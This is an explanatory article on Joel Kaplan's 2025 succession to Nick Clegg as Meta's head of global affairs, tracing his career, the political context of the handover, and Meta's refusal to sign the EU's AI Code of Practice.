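# Joel Kaplan's succession to lead Meta Global Affairs and its effect on the company's AI policy

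## Kaplan's career and Meta's policy office before 2025

On 2 January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, announced that Joel Kaplan would replace Nick Clegg as its head of global affairs. Kaplan, a Republican lawyer, had been a deputy chief of staff in George W. Bush's White House. Clegg had been deputy prime minister of the United Kingdom and leader of the centre-left Liberal Democrats.

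Meta's global affairs office deals with governments. Its staff lobby legislators and regulators, answer for the company in public on political questions, and have a large part in setting the rules on what users may post. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, made Nick Clegg president of global affairs in February 2022. He wrote that Clegg would lead the company "on all our policy matters", including its dealings with governments that were considering new rules (SiliconANGLE, *Mark Zuckerberg elevates policy chief Nick Clegg to a bigger role*, 2022). *Facebook's unlikely new public face* (Kahn, 2022), a Fortune profile of Clegg, quotes Zuckerberg's explanation that he led on products and Sheryl Sandberg, then chief operating officer, led on the business, and that Meta needed somebody of the same rank for policy.

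Meta builds large AI models and has let outsiders download many of them, and lawmakers in Brussels, Washington and the American states have been writing rules for such models. The head of global affairs has a large say in which of those rules Meta supports or fights and what arguments it uses, and often signs the public statements. Zuckerberg decides what Meta builds and whether to give a model away, because those are product decisions. A new policy chief can therefore change Meta's arguments and allies fairly quickly while the product decisions they defend stay the same.

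### From the Marines to Facebook

Kaplan spent four years as an artillery officer in the US Marine Corps between Harvard College and Harvard Law School. He then clerked for J. Michael Luttig, a federal appeals judge, and for Justice Antonin Scalia of the Supreme Court. Meta's official biography and the Bush Center's *Joel Kaplan* both give this history. Kaplan was a Democrat as a student and registered as a Republican in the late 1990s.

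In the summer of 2000 Kaplan joined Bush's presidential campaign, which sent him to Florida that November to observe the recount in Miami-Dade County. Republican protesters, many of them political staff from Washington, crowded the counting office in what became known as the Brooks Brothers riot. Some accounts list Kaplan as a participant. Benjamin Wofford, who profiled Kaplan for Wired, gave a more exact account in *One Man's Outsized Influence on Facebook- and the World*, an interview with Hendrix (2022). Wofford said Kaplan was inside the room as an observer and, with a colleague, refused to go out and calm the crowd unless the election board agreed to move the count downstairs. The board abandoned the count a few hours later.

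Kaplan stayed in the Bush administration for all eight years. He was a special assistant for policy in the chief of staff's office from 2001 to 2003, deputy director of the Office of Management and Budget from 2003 to 2006, and deputy chief of staff for policy from 2006 to 2009. In the last job, he was in charge of developing and carrying out the president's policy agenda. Wofford says Kaplan played a part in the late decision not to regulate greenhouse gases, against the wishes of Bush's head of the Environmental Protection Agency.

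Wofford describes Kaplan as "an expert negotiator, hugely respected on the Hill by both Democrats and Republicans". Kaplan reached a compromise with congressional Democrats on rewriting the law on foreign intelligence surveillance. He then tried to do the same for immigration reform, which most Democrats favoured, but Bush's own party defeated it. A former White House colleague told Wofford that Kaplan concluded from the two experiences that Democrats would listen to reason and that losing the Republicans was the greater danger.

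After leaving the White House, Kaplan ran public affairs for Energy Future Holdings, a Texas energy company. Facebook hired him in May 2011 as vice president for US public policy, when its Washington office was small and spent much of its effort teaching members of Congress to use the site. He became vice president for global public policy in October 2014 and still held that post when Clegg arrived.

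### Kaplan's influence inside the company

In December 2015 Donald Trump, then a candidate for the Republican nomination, posted a video on Facebook calling for a ban on Muslims entering the United States. The Washington Post reconstructed the company's response from internal documents and interviews with more than a dozen current and former employees, in an investigation that NDTV republished as *Mark Zuckerberg Wanted To Sanction Trump, Then Facebook Did This* (2020). Zuckerberg said in meetings that the video disgusted him and he wanted it removed. Monika Bickert, a policy vice president, drafted four options: remove the video as hate speech, make a single exception for it, exempt political discourse in general, or weaken the rules for everyone. A spokesman said that nobody seriously considered the fourth. The Post's sources said Kaplan was among those who talked Zuckerberg out of removing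 the video. The executives settled on an unwritten allowance for newsworthy political speech. According to Wofford, Kaplan joined the key meeting remotely from India and spoke first, warning of a Republican backlash. Wofford credits the New York Times with reporting that Kaplan said "Don't poke the bear."

A public version followed in October 2016. In *Input From Community and Partners On Our Community Standards* (2016), Kaplan and Justin Osofsky, Facebook's vice president for global operations, promised to allow more material that people found "newsworthy, significant, or important to the public interest", even if it might break the site's rules. They wrote about images of nudity and violence and did not mention Trump or any other politician. This fits the explanation the Facebook spokesman gave the Post, that the policy came after moderators had taken down the Vietnam War photograph of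 a naked girl fleeing napalm. Bickert said that executives had kept Trump's video up because they took it as a position on immigration policy, and that she did not recall the document with the options. The two histories are compatible, since the Post dates the informal allowance to the Trump video and the written policy to the following year.

The dispute over ranking came about two years after the video. Facebook was reworking its news feed to favour posts by friends and family over posts by publishers. Three people told the Post that Kaplan asked whether the change would hurt right-leaning publishers more than others. Company data showed that it would, and Kaplan successfully pushed for adjustments that he considered more even-handed. The Outline's *Conservative publishers hit hardest by Facebook News Feed change* used engagement data from BuzzSumo and found the steepest losses among conservative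 and right-wing publishers in the weeks after Facebook announced the change in January 2018. Those losses do not by themselves show that the new ranking was unfair. According to the Post, Facebook had also found that conservative outlets published more content that broke its rules. Any feed designed to limit misinformation will most reduce the reach of the outlets that publish the most of it.

The Wall Street Journal's December 2018 profile, as summarised in the Benton Institute's *Facebook's Lonely Conservative Takes on a Power Position*, reported that Kaplan now also had a say in whether some news feed products launched at all, which engineers and product teams had long decided themselves. One such project was Common Ground, which was meant to make users with opposing politics less hostile to each other. Kaplan objected that it could bring accusations of bias against conservatives, and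 Facebook shelved it in late summer 2018. Wofford adds that Kaplan called the project paternalistic and ran the review sessions in which most of its bolder ideas were dropped, but that Zuckerberg personally vetoed or weakened some of the remaining ones.

On 27 September 2018, Kaplan sat behind Brett Kavanaugh, a friend and former White House colleague, while the Senate questioned Kavanaugh about an allegation of sexual assault. Many Facebook employees read this as the company endorsing Kavanaugh's nomination to the Supreme Court. The Wall Street Journal and Mike Isaac of the New York Times first reported the anger inside the company. According to Axios' summary of their reporting, *Facebook exec's Kavanaugh appearance riles firm's staff* (2018), Zuckerberg told staff that he would not have gone himself, and Sandberg said she had told Kaplan it was a mistake. Kaplan apologised in a memo. Zuckerberg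 also said that Kaplan had broken no company rule, according to the Associated Press' *A rift at Facebook after exec attends Kavanaugh hearing* (2018), and Kaplan kept his job.

Critics inside the company saw a pattern of favours to Republicans. Meta has denied the charge, according to *Meta taps Republican Joel Kaplan to lead global policy team* (2025), a Reuters report published by Interaksyon. Wofford puts more weight on how the company was organised. The people who set the rules on political speech and the people who lobbied politicians both answered to Kaplan, and two prominent former managers, Samidh Chakrabarti and Alex Stamos, wanted Facebook to separate those jobs. Wofford conceded that anyone in Kaplan's position would have come under suspicion. Nor was Kaplan acting against his chief executive's wishes. Wofford describes the two men as having something close to a "mind meld". These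 fights were all about speech and American party politics, so they are good evidence of how Kaplan handles political risk but rather poor evidence of what he thinks about AI.

### Clegg's tenure, with Kaplan as deputy

Facebook announced on 19 October 2018 that Clegg would become vice president for global affairs and communications. He replaced Elliot Schrage, who had run both policy and communications, as Axios reported in *Facebook's next policy chief will inherit a company under siege* (2018) when Schrage's departure became public. Kaplan, who ran only the policy side, kept his post, and the company filled the job above him from outside.

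It is less clear why Facebook did not promote Kaplan. The Kavanaugh affair began three weeks before Clegg's appointment, but the talks with Clegg had begun over the summer, according to Bloomberg News' *Facebook hires ex-U.K. deputy PM Nick Clegg as global affairs head* (2018). Facebook's worst regulatory trouble was then in Europe. British authorities were investigating how the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of users, and EU lawmakers were threatening large fines. Clegg had sat in the European Parliament and spoke several European languages. Sandberg said the company needed "new perspectives". Kahn reports that Zuckerberg chose Clegg over several American candidates, including former Obama officials. Neither Bloomberg News nor Kahn says whether Kaplan wanted the job.

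Clegg accepted regulation in some areas to keep more freedom in others. In his application memo, he argued that the public thought Facebook had too much power and that elected governments, not one company, should police speech. He helped write a March 2019 Washington Post article, published under Zuckerberg's name, explaining why the company would now welcome more rules. He set up the Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews Meta's hardest content decisions. His spokesperson told Kahn that Meta might once have tried to block the EU's two big technology laws of 2022, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, but had instead worked to make them "workable". Ben Scott, who ran a group campaigning for strict regulation, replied that he knew of no provision in the Digital Services Act that Meta had managed to change.

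Clegg shared some of Kaplan's positions, though the two differed in emphasis. In September 2019, Clegg announced that Facebook's fact-checkers would not assess politicians' claims and that most of its speech rules would not apply to politicians, which considerably extended the 2015 allowance. After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Zuckerberg, Sandberg, Kaplan and Clegg agreed during a call to suspend Trump's account for 24 hours. Clegg then argued for the indefinite ban that Zuckerberg adopted. Semafor's *Meta will appoint Republican Joel Kaplan to lead global policy team* (2025) notes that Clegg was still publicly defending content moderation in September 2024.

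Clegg reported to Sandberg before his 2022 promotion and to both Sandberg and Zuckerberg after it, according to Ad Age. Kaplan's colleagues told Wofford that none of this weakened Kaplan. Some thought a famous front man gave him useful cover, since Kaplan almost never spoke to the press.

### Meta's AI positions in 2023 and 2024

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets by training. Companies such as OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models on their own servers and sell access. An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download, run on their own machines and modify. Open release became contentious in debates on AI law because the developer cannot recall the weights, see what people do with them, or prevent someone from training away the safeguards. Meta calls its models "open source", but the licence for Llama, its family of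 language models, forbids some uses and requires the very largest companies to ask Meta's permission, restrictions that ordinary open-source licences do not impose.

Meta released the first Llama to researchers in February 2023 and a version for commercial use that July. The fullest defence of releasing models openly was a July 2024 letter signed by Zuckerberg, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He argued that developers want models they can adapt, run cheaply and use without handing their data to a supplier, and that outside scrutiny makes open models safer. He acknowledged that openness also served Meta, which does not depend on selling access to models and so loses little by giving them away. Meta also did not want a rival to control the technology its products rely on, as Apple controls the iPhone. He added that closing American models would not keep them from China, because a determined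 state could steal them, but would deprive universities and small firms of them.

In August 2024 Zuckerberg and Daniel Ek, the head of Spotify, also argued in a joint article that fragmented and inconsistently applied EU rules were holding back open-source AI. They objected that privacy regulators had told Meta to delay training on European adults' public posts. In July, Meta had announced that it would withhold its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for such models was still in draft when Clegg left.

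In the United States, Meta was more accommodating towards the White House than towards state legislators. Clegg represented the company in July 2023 when seven AI developers made voluntary safety commitments to President Biden. A year later, Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic misuse. Meta argued that it would discourage open releases. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

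Clegg published *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* on 4 November 2024, the day before the election that returned Trump to office and two months before Kaplan succeeded him. In it, he offered Meta's Llama models to US defence and security agencies and to contractors including Lockheed Martin, Palantir, Anduril and Scale AI. Llama's terms of use barred military applications, so Meta had to make an exception. Scale AI was adapting Llama to help plan operations and identify adversaries' weak points, and Oracle was using it to summarise aircraft maintenance records. Clegg's main argument was that the world would probably settle on one open system for AI, as it had with Linux and Android, "whether the United States engages or not", and that an American system would be better for America and other democracies than a Chinese one. He also wrote that governments should use AI for security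 in line with international law and with a declaration on responsible military AI that the United States and many of its allies had endorsed.

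## The January 2025 handover and how it was read

Trump won the election the day after Clegg's article appeared, and Meta had reason to worry about him. In March 2024 he had called Facebook "an enemy of the people". In a picture book published before the vote, he wrote that Zuckerberg would "spend the rest of his life in prison" if he did anything illegal during the election. Vanian reported for CNBC, in *Why Meta had to 'bend the knee to Trump'*, that Meta's security staff then studied how a president might turn the Justice Department and the intelligence agencies against Zuckerberg and what it would cost to defend him. The Federal Trade Commission was also suing to make Meta sell Instagram and WhatsApp, in a case from Trump's first term that was due for trial in 2025.

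### From the Mar-a-Lago dinner to the settlement

Zuckerberg had started to repair his relationship with Trump before the election. After the attempt on Trump's life in July 2024, he called Trump's reaction "badass". He also phoned Trump to apologise for a fact-check label that Meta had wrongly put on a photograph of him, according to Bloomberg's *Zuckerberg Pivots Harder Toward Trump as Political Winds Shift*. In August he wrote to the House Judiciary Committee that the Biden administration had been wrong to press Meta to take down posts about Covid-19.

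On 27 November, Zuckerberg had dinner with Trump at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida estate, and brought a pair of Meta's smart glasses as a gift. Late in the year he met Stephen Miller, a Trump adviser, and blamed Sandberg for an old inclusion policy at Facebook, according to a New York Times report summarised by Fortune (2025). In December Meta gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, which Reuters called a departure from past practice.

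Kaplan posted photographs that month of himself with Trump and Vice President-elect JD Vance at the New York Stock Exchange. The occasion was a ceremony honoring Trump as Time magazine's Person of the Year, according to Capacity Media's *Ex-bush official Joel Kaplan to lead Meta's global affairs*. Kaplan was still Clegg's deputy, but dealing with Republicans had been his job for years, so the photographs are weak evidence that Zuckerberg had already picked him.

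Semafor broke the news of the succession on the afternoon of 2 January, and Clegg confirmed it in posts on Facebook and X. Kaplan became chief global affairs officer, and Clegg would stay for a few months to help with the handover. Kevin Martin, another Republican, took Kaplan's old post as vice president for global public policy. Martin had been a lawyer on Bush's campaign and chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, and he had worked for Meta since 2015, according to Bloomberg's *Meta's Clegg to Exit; Kaplan Promoted to Global Affairs Chief* (2025). Meta's general counsel, Jennifer Newstead, had been the State Department's top legal adviser under Trump, so people who had served Republican presidents now ran both the policy and legal departments.

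On 6 January Meta announced that Dana White would join its board. White ran the Ultimate Fighting Championship and had celebrated with Trump on election night. The next morning, in the video *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, Zuckerberg (2025) said it was time to return to the company's "roots around free expression" and complained that governments and "legacy media" had pushed for ever more censorship. Meta would stop using outside fact-checkers in the United States and let users write corrections instead. It would also lift many limits on what people could say about immigration and gender, and move its moderation teams from California to Texas. Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* (2025) suggested that a less noticed change might matter most. Meta's automated filters would now look only for serious offences such as terrorism and drug dealing, and moderators would consider lesser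 ones only when a user complained.

Kaplan explained the changes on *Fox and Friends*, Trump's favourite television news programme. Meta had reportedly warned Trump's officials in advance, while the fact-checkers found out that morning. Trump, who watched the interview, told reporters that Meta had "come a long way" and said of Kaplan, "The man was very impressive." He also said the change was "probably" a result of his threats.

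On 10 January Meta told staff it was ending its diversity programmes. It abolished the post of chief diversity officer, dropped its hiring goals for women and minorities, and stopped giving priority to minority-owned suppliers. Kaplan defended the cuts in an interview with Fox News Digital. Joe Rogan released a podcast interview of nearly three hours in which Zuckerberg said Biden's officials used to yell at Meta's staff over Covid posts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, once a Trump critic, cozies up to the president* (2025). Zuckerberg was back at Mar-a-Lago the same day. On 20 January he joined Trump's family and cabinet picks on the dais at the inauguration. At the end of the month Meta agreed to pay $25 million to settle Trump's 2021 lawsuit over the suspension of his accounts.

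In March 2025, Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy director, accused Kaplan of sexual harassment in her memoir *Careless People*. Meta said an investigation had cleared him.

### Clegg's account of his departure

Clegg and Zuckerberg both presented the handover as the orderly promotion of a deputy. In a post quoted in The Hill's *Joel Kaplan to replace Nick Clegg as Meta global policy leader*, Clegg wrote that "this is the right time for me to move on" and that he was "simply thrilled" for Kaplan. He called Kaplan "the right person for the right job at the right time" and well suited to setting strategy as social and political expectations of technology changed. That was the closest either man came to mentioning the election. Zuckerberg thanked Clegg for advancing Meta's "voice and values around the world" and its "vision for AI and the metaverse", and said he was excited about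 Kaplan because of his long experience with the company's policy work. Kaplan called the news "bittersweet".

It is unclear how long Clegg had been planning to leave. Salon's *Mark Zuckerberg puts Republican in charge of policy* (2025) stated that Clegg had announced his plans to resign long before the election, but the reports by Semafor, Bloomberg and Reuters mention no such announcement. Clegg's friends attributed the decision to thoughts about how to spend the rest of his working life. Hayward's New Statesman article *Has Facebook fallen in behind Trump?* (2025) reported that explanation but considered Trump's victory a more plausible one. Clegg's colleagues had always assumed that he would eventually return to British politics.

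Clegg has since given the election more weight. At the Liberal Democrats' conference in September 2025, he said that he "chose to leave" because he feared he was becoming "an insider" (Dunn, *Nick Clegg saves the internet*, 2025). He had thought of his job as telling Zuckerberg what others did not dare to. He said that after the election Silicon Valley decided to "join themselves at the hip with this new Trump administration", and "I wouldn't have been very helpful". He also said he did not think the people around Trump particularly liked him. He was probably right, since he had argued for Trump's indefinite ban in 2021, and in the autumn of 2024 he had called Elon Musk, by then one of Trump's closest advisers, a "puppet master" who had turned X into a partisan hobby horse.

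Clegg, like anyone leaving such a well-paid job, had an interest in saying that he chose to go. But his account and his critics' agree that Trump's victory made him much less useful to Meta, and differ only over whether he or Zuckerberg acted on that first.

Clegg's book, *How to Save the Internet*, came out in September 2025 but did not settle the matter. Albergotti (2025), in *Former Meta exec Nick Clegg*, says that it is no tell-all and that it heaps praise on Zuckerberg. On AI, Clegg rejects the belief, common in Washington, that the United States can beat China and go on dominating the technology. He argues that American protectionism would push allies to build their own AI industries or turn to China for help, and that America should share data and infrastructure with friendly countries while it still can. In his November 2024 article for Meta, he also treated China as the alternative,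 but he was far more confident that American technology would win. Clegg also told Albergotti that Meta was moving very fast on AI and "needs to do more on the why".

In 2026 Clegg similarly said that Silicon Valley had embraced Trump's movement for many reasons, "some high-minded and some more self-interest", according to Computer Weekly.

### What commentators made of it

Many of the first commentators saw the handover as appeasement. The Irish Times cited Clegg's phrase about the right time and remarked that the politics were so plain that there was no need to say "it's because of Trump". Its columnist put Meta somewhere in the middle of a scale of technology companies that ran from "anticipatory obedience" to open cheerleading. Hayward called Clegg's departure a message that Zuckerberg did not want to cause Trump trouble. Critics had already been using the word "appeasement" for weeks.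 *Appeasement Watch* (2024), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, applied it to the inaugural donation on 12 December, before anyone outside Meta knew that Kaplan would be promoted.

Dave Lee, a technology columnist for Bloomberg Opinion, agreed that Zuckerberg was pandering but doubted that he was giving anything up. In a column republished by the Taipei Times (2025), Lee counted Kaplan's promotion as one step in "the MAGA storming of Menlo Park", where Meta has its headquarters. He argued that Zuckerberg had never believed in fact-checking, had adopted it under pressure after the 2016 election, and now had the political cover to drop it. When Lee asked Meta for examples of the fact-checkers' bias, a spokesman sent three items, none of which Lee considered evidence of a systematic problem. If Lee is right, Zuckerberg needed Kaplan only to help him say publicly what he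 already thought.

Liz Hoffman of Semafor took a more businesslike view and called Kaplan "the right man for the moment". Chief executives wanted things from the new administration, such as visas for skilled workers, and feared retribution. They could also see their employees and customers becoming more conservative. Katie Harbath, a former public policy director at Facebook, told CNBC that Meta makes a similar adjustment after every major American election. After 2016 Zuckerberg toured the country and wrote a manifesto about community, and after 2020 the company took a harder line on Covid misinformation. "In 2028, they'll recalibrate again," she said. Clegg's own appointment fits this pattern, since it came when Facebook's worst troubles were in Europe.

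Hoffman and the critics of appeasement largely agree about the motive but disagree about whether it was discreditable. The answer depends less on Kaplan than on what else Meta did that month. It is ordinary for a company to put a Republican in charge of lobbying a Republican government, but Meta also rewrote its hate speech rules within the same week and paid the president $25 million before the end of the month. Those actions are harder to explain as staffing decisions. Kaplan would also have been an odd choice if Zuckerberg had only wanted to flatter Trump. Kaplan gave money to Jeb Bush and Marco Rubio in the 2016 primaries, although he interviewed for a post in Trump's first administration in December 2016.

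Others thought the gesture too obvious to work. The Spectator's *Mark Zuckerberg could regret Nick Clegg's Meta departure* (2025) granted that befriending Trump made commercial sense for a company he could try to break up, but warned that he would notice the cynicism and might hold it against Zuckerberg. The Independent also called it "a rather transparent gesture". Trump did notice, but he seems to have been pleased. Within a week he was praising Kaplan and crediting his own threats. In August 2025, Platformer's *Everything Mark Zuckerberg has gotten from Donald Trump so far* described the administration as fighting battles for Zuckerberg around the world.

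The longer-term form of this worry has held up better, though nothing that happened in January 2025 could settle it. Semafor reported that some people in the industry feared companies were overcorrecting, given how often the White House changes hands. It also quoted Eugene Robinson of the Washington Post, who reminded business leaders how much they owed to the rule of law, open immigration and public research funding. Analysts at BNP Paribas Exane told investors that Meta's moves offered "potential for near-term payback, but also medium-term risk", because more extreme content could drive away advertisers and attract the attention of European regulators.

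The Spectator also claimed that Clegg never had real power, so his departure would change very little. This goes too far, given his part in Trump's ban and in creating the Oversight Board. A better argument for continuity starts from Kaplan. During Trump's first term the company "frequently deferred to Kaplan behind closed doors" on content rules, according to a Washington Post investigation that The Irish News ran as *Inside Mark Zuckerberg's Trump pivot*. Facebook has dismissed such claims in the past, as the Financial Times' *Meta global affairs chief Nick Clegg to be replaced* (2025) noted. If the Post is right, the new title mostly made Kaplan's existing influence official. Nu Wexler, who used to work in public relations for Meta, told the Post that the company had made its concessions quietly in Trump's first term and was now "leaning into those changes much harder". Kaplan's job also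 became more public, and he went from almost never speaking to the press to explaining Meta's decisions on television.

### Who made the decisions

*Inside Mark Zuckerberg's Sprint to Remake Meta for the Trump Era* (Isaac, Frenkel and Conger, New York Times) gives the most detailed account of how the speech rules changed, based on interviews with more than a dozen current and former employees, executives and advisers. After visiting Mar-a-Lago, Zuckerberg decided on sweeping changes and assembled no more than a dozen people, who worked out the details in video meetings and late-night group chats. He was ready to announce the changes by New Year's Day. Meta normally takes months over such changes and consults employees and outside groups, but this time even people on its policy and integrity teams were surprised. Many senior leaders had little or no say, according to Platformer's *Meta goes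 mask-off*.

Kaplan, Martin and the head of communications, David Ginsberg, were in the small group, according to a passage from the Times report quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). The passage does not list Clegg, who was still their boss. Kaplan therefore helped prepare the new rules while he was still a deputy, so his promotion cannot have caused them. He may well have argued for them, since he had opposed restrictions on political speech for a decade, but none of these reports describes what he said in the meetings.

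Accounts differ on how old the plans were. Isaac and colleagues describe a six-week sprint. Axios' sources said that almost all of the month's moves had been in preparation for months and that Zuckerberg had been considering some of them for years. Both accounts can be true if the ideas were old and the new rulebook was written in a hurry. Axios, which counted Kaplan's promotion among the announcements, also reported that Meta deliberately packed them into nine days to get Trump's attention.

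Zuckerberg did much of the political work himself that winter, dining with Trump, meeting Miller and recording the video. In earlier years he had tried to leave such work to subordinates and had sent Clegg around the world. *Meta appoints executive with Republican ties to lead global policy* (2025), a New York Times report carried by the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, described Clegg's role as "a kind of head of state for Meta". Zuckerberg told Rogan that he had "a much greater command now of what I think the policy should be". He also met less resistance than he once would have. Meta had laid off 21,000 people in 2022 and 2023, many from the teams most willing to object, and people familiar with the company's thinking told CNBC that this had made broad changes easier.

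Zuckerberg's motives are harder to establish. The people who spoke to Isaac and colleagues said the changes both suited the new politics and reflected views he already held and no longer wanted to keep quiet. He had complained to friends, including the investor and Meta board member Marc Andreessen, that progressives were policing speech. Bloomberg could not tell whether he had changed his beliefs or made a business calculation.

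The dates are good evidence that the election mattered, as Clegg and Trump have both said. They do little to show whether Zuckerberg had always disliked fact-checking or was afraid of prosecution, because in either case he would have waited until Trump won. They also do not show that Kaplan's rise caused anything else that happened in January, because Zuckerberg could have chosen him and rewritten the rules for the same reason. If Salon is right that Clegg had long been planning to leave, some of the timing may have been convenient rather than planned.

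### How little of it concerned AI

Very few commentators discussed AI in the first days. Bloomberg's report of 2 January did not mention it, and neither did Hayward, the Irish Times or the Spectator. They wrote about Trump, content moderation and the danger of a break-up. Semafor noted that Clegg had discussed AI policy at the White House and had expanded Meta's influence in Brussels over AI rules, but did not consider what Kaplan might do differently.

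AI came up about a week later, in reporting on what Zuckerberg wanted from Trump. People familiar with Meta's plans told CNBC that he needed White House support while the company built data centres. The administration could also write looser AI rules than the European Union's. Harbath told Bloomberg that much of the company's future, "from AI to how it can operate", would depend on the administration's decisions.

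Another worry was that Musk, who owned the competitor xAI, had a place in Trump's White House that could put Meta at a disadvantage on AI policy, according to a CNBC report that Newsio reposted. But its sources said Zuckerberg cared more about gaining an advantage over Apple. These were all Zuckerberg's aims, and Clegg would have had to pursue them too if he had stayed. None of the reports attributed a position on AI to Kaplan.

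## Meta's AI policy under Kaplan in 2025

Kaplan first set out Meta's position on AI in Brussels, a month after the company announced his promotion. The EU's AI Act places legal duties on any company that offers a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many tasks, such as Llama or the models behind ChatGPT) in Europe. Independent experts were drafting a voluntary Code of Practice to show companies how to meet those duties. Kaplan said Meta would not sign the draft, and in July 2025 the company refused to sign the final version.

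### What the code asks

The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. All makers of general-purpose models can use the first two. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the third concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models, which the AI Act treats as posing "systemic risk".

Under the transparency chapter, a developer fills in a standard form for each model, covering its design, licence, training data, computing power and energy use. The developer keeps the form for ten years and gives it to the EU's AI Office on request. The copyright chapter deals mainly with collecting text from the web. Developers promise not to bypass paywalls, to obey the files that websites use to restrict crawlers, and to skip sites that European authorities list as persistent infringers. They also try to stop their models from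 reproducing protected works, and they give rights holders a way to complain.

Developers have much more to do under the safety chapter, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Before release, a developer writes a framework that defines tiers of risk, tests the model against scenarios of serious harm, and sends the AI Office a report. It may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. After release, it monitors how people use the model, gives independent evaluators free access, and reports serious incidents, within two days if they affect critical infrastructure.

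Parts of this are awkward for a company that gives its weights away, because the code's remedies for an unacceptable risk include restricting the model's use and withdrawing it from the market. The commitment to protect a model from theft does end once the developer releases it publicly, and free, open-source models are exempt from the documentation rules. But *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so it is little help to a company releasing a frontier model. By Meta's own figures, its largest Llama model of 2024 used nearly four times the computing power at which the Act presumes systemic risk.

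A company that does not sign the EU code of practice must still obey the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it must show the AI Office by other means that it complies, for instance by comparing its own measures with the code's. It may also get more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about what it is doing. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Companies can sign or withdraw at any time, so Meta could still sign.

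### From the February draft to the July refusal

At a Meta event in Brussels on 4 February 2025, Kaplan said the draft European AI Code of Practice added rules that "go beyond the AI Act in ways that are, frankly, unworkable" (Kroet, *Meta top official warns penalising US companies will not make EU competitive*). He said Meta would not sign the draft "as it stands today", which left room to sign a revised version. He also urged Europe to embrace open AI and warned that China would be the only winner if Europe and the United States did not work together. He said the draft put "unnecessary hurdles" in the way of Western open-source models (Stieffatre, 2025, *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is “infeasible”*). Eight technology lobby groups had already complained in January that the code went further than the law.

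Google took a similar position. Nover reports in *Silicon Valley and Washington push back against Europe* that Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, called the draft a "step in the wrong direction". On 11 February Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that European rules should not "strangle" the AI industry. The Commission withdrew a proposed law that would have made technology companies pay for harm done by their AI. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission was softening its rules to encourage innovation, not because of American pressure.

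By July, some European companies, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, were asking the EU to postpone the AI Act by two years. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that there would be "no stop the clock", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

The European Commission published the final AI Code of Practice on 10 July, and Kaplan rejected it on LinkedIn eight days later. "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI," he wrote. He objected that the code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and included "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also said it would "throttle" the development of advanced models in Europe and hold back European companies wanting to build on them, according to Kroet's *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*. A Commission spokesperson answered that the code was voluntary but "a solid benchmark",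 and that companies choosing another route risked closer scrutiny, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta will not sign EU AI code of conduct*.

Kaplan did not say which provisions he meant, which makes his objections hard to assess. The complaint about uncertainty is the weaker of the two, because a company that does not sign the code knows less about what the AI Office will accept. It has some merit on copyright, because a developer that fully follows the copyright chapter can still lose in court, where national judges and the EU's Court of Justice decide what copyright law requires. Other companies were more specific about where the code went too far. Google complained of departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets. Stieffatre reports in *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice* that Musk's xAI called the copyright provisions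 "over-reach".

Google nevertheless signed the whole EU AI code, and xAI signed the safety chapter. OpenAI had said before Kaplan's announcement that it would sign, and saw the code as a workable way to meet EU rules and expand in Europe, according to The Decoder. Anthropic was the most enthusiastic. It said the code's safety frameworks built on its own policy for managing dangerous capabilities, so it was probably giving up less by signing than Meta would have. *Google will sign up to EU's AI Code despite concerns* (Kroet, 2025) noted that Meta was the only large American technology company that had refused when Google announced its decision on 30 July.

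Meta's open models do not fully explain why it alone did not sign. Mistral and IBM also release open-weight models, and both signed. Mistral did so even though it had been among the companies asking for a two-year delay.

Meta opposed the EU's AI rules before Kaplan's promotion. Under Clegg, the company had withheld its multimodal models from Europe, and Zuckerberg had attacked the rules in an article with Daniel Ek. But Clegg usually accepted European laws and tried to make them "workable", and he left before he had to decide on a finished code. He might have signed it with complaints, as Walker did. Meta's refusal to sign is therefore one of the more plausible examples of a change that came with Kaplan, although such an important decision would presumably have needed Zuckerberg's agreement.

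### Meta and the AI Office since August 2026

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand information, test models, order changes, and restrict or recall a model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing a request for information can also lead to a fine, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Meta's revenue was $56.31 billion in the first quarter of 2026 alone, so the maximum fine would be several billion dollars. The AI Office prefers to begin with technical discussions and will use these powers when those discussions are not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

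*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that Meta had still not signed the code three days before enforcement began. The AI Office then had 34 people working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which campaigns for strict enforcement, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. Meta would probably be one of them. In September its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, described its Muse Spark 1.3 model as competitive with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

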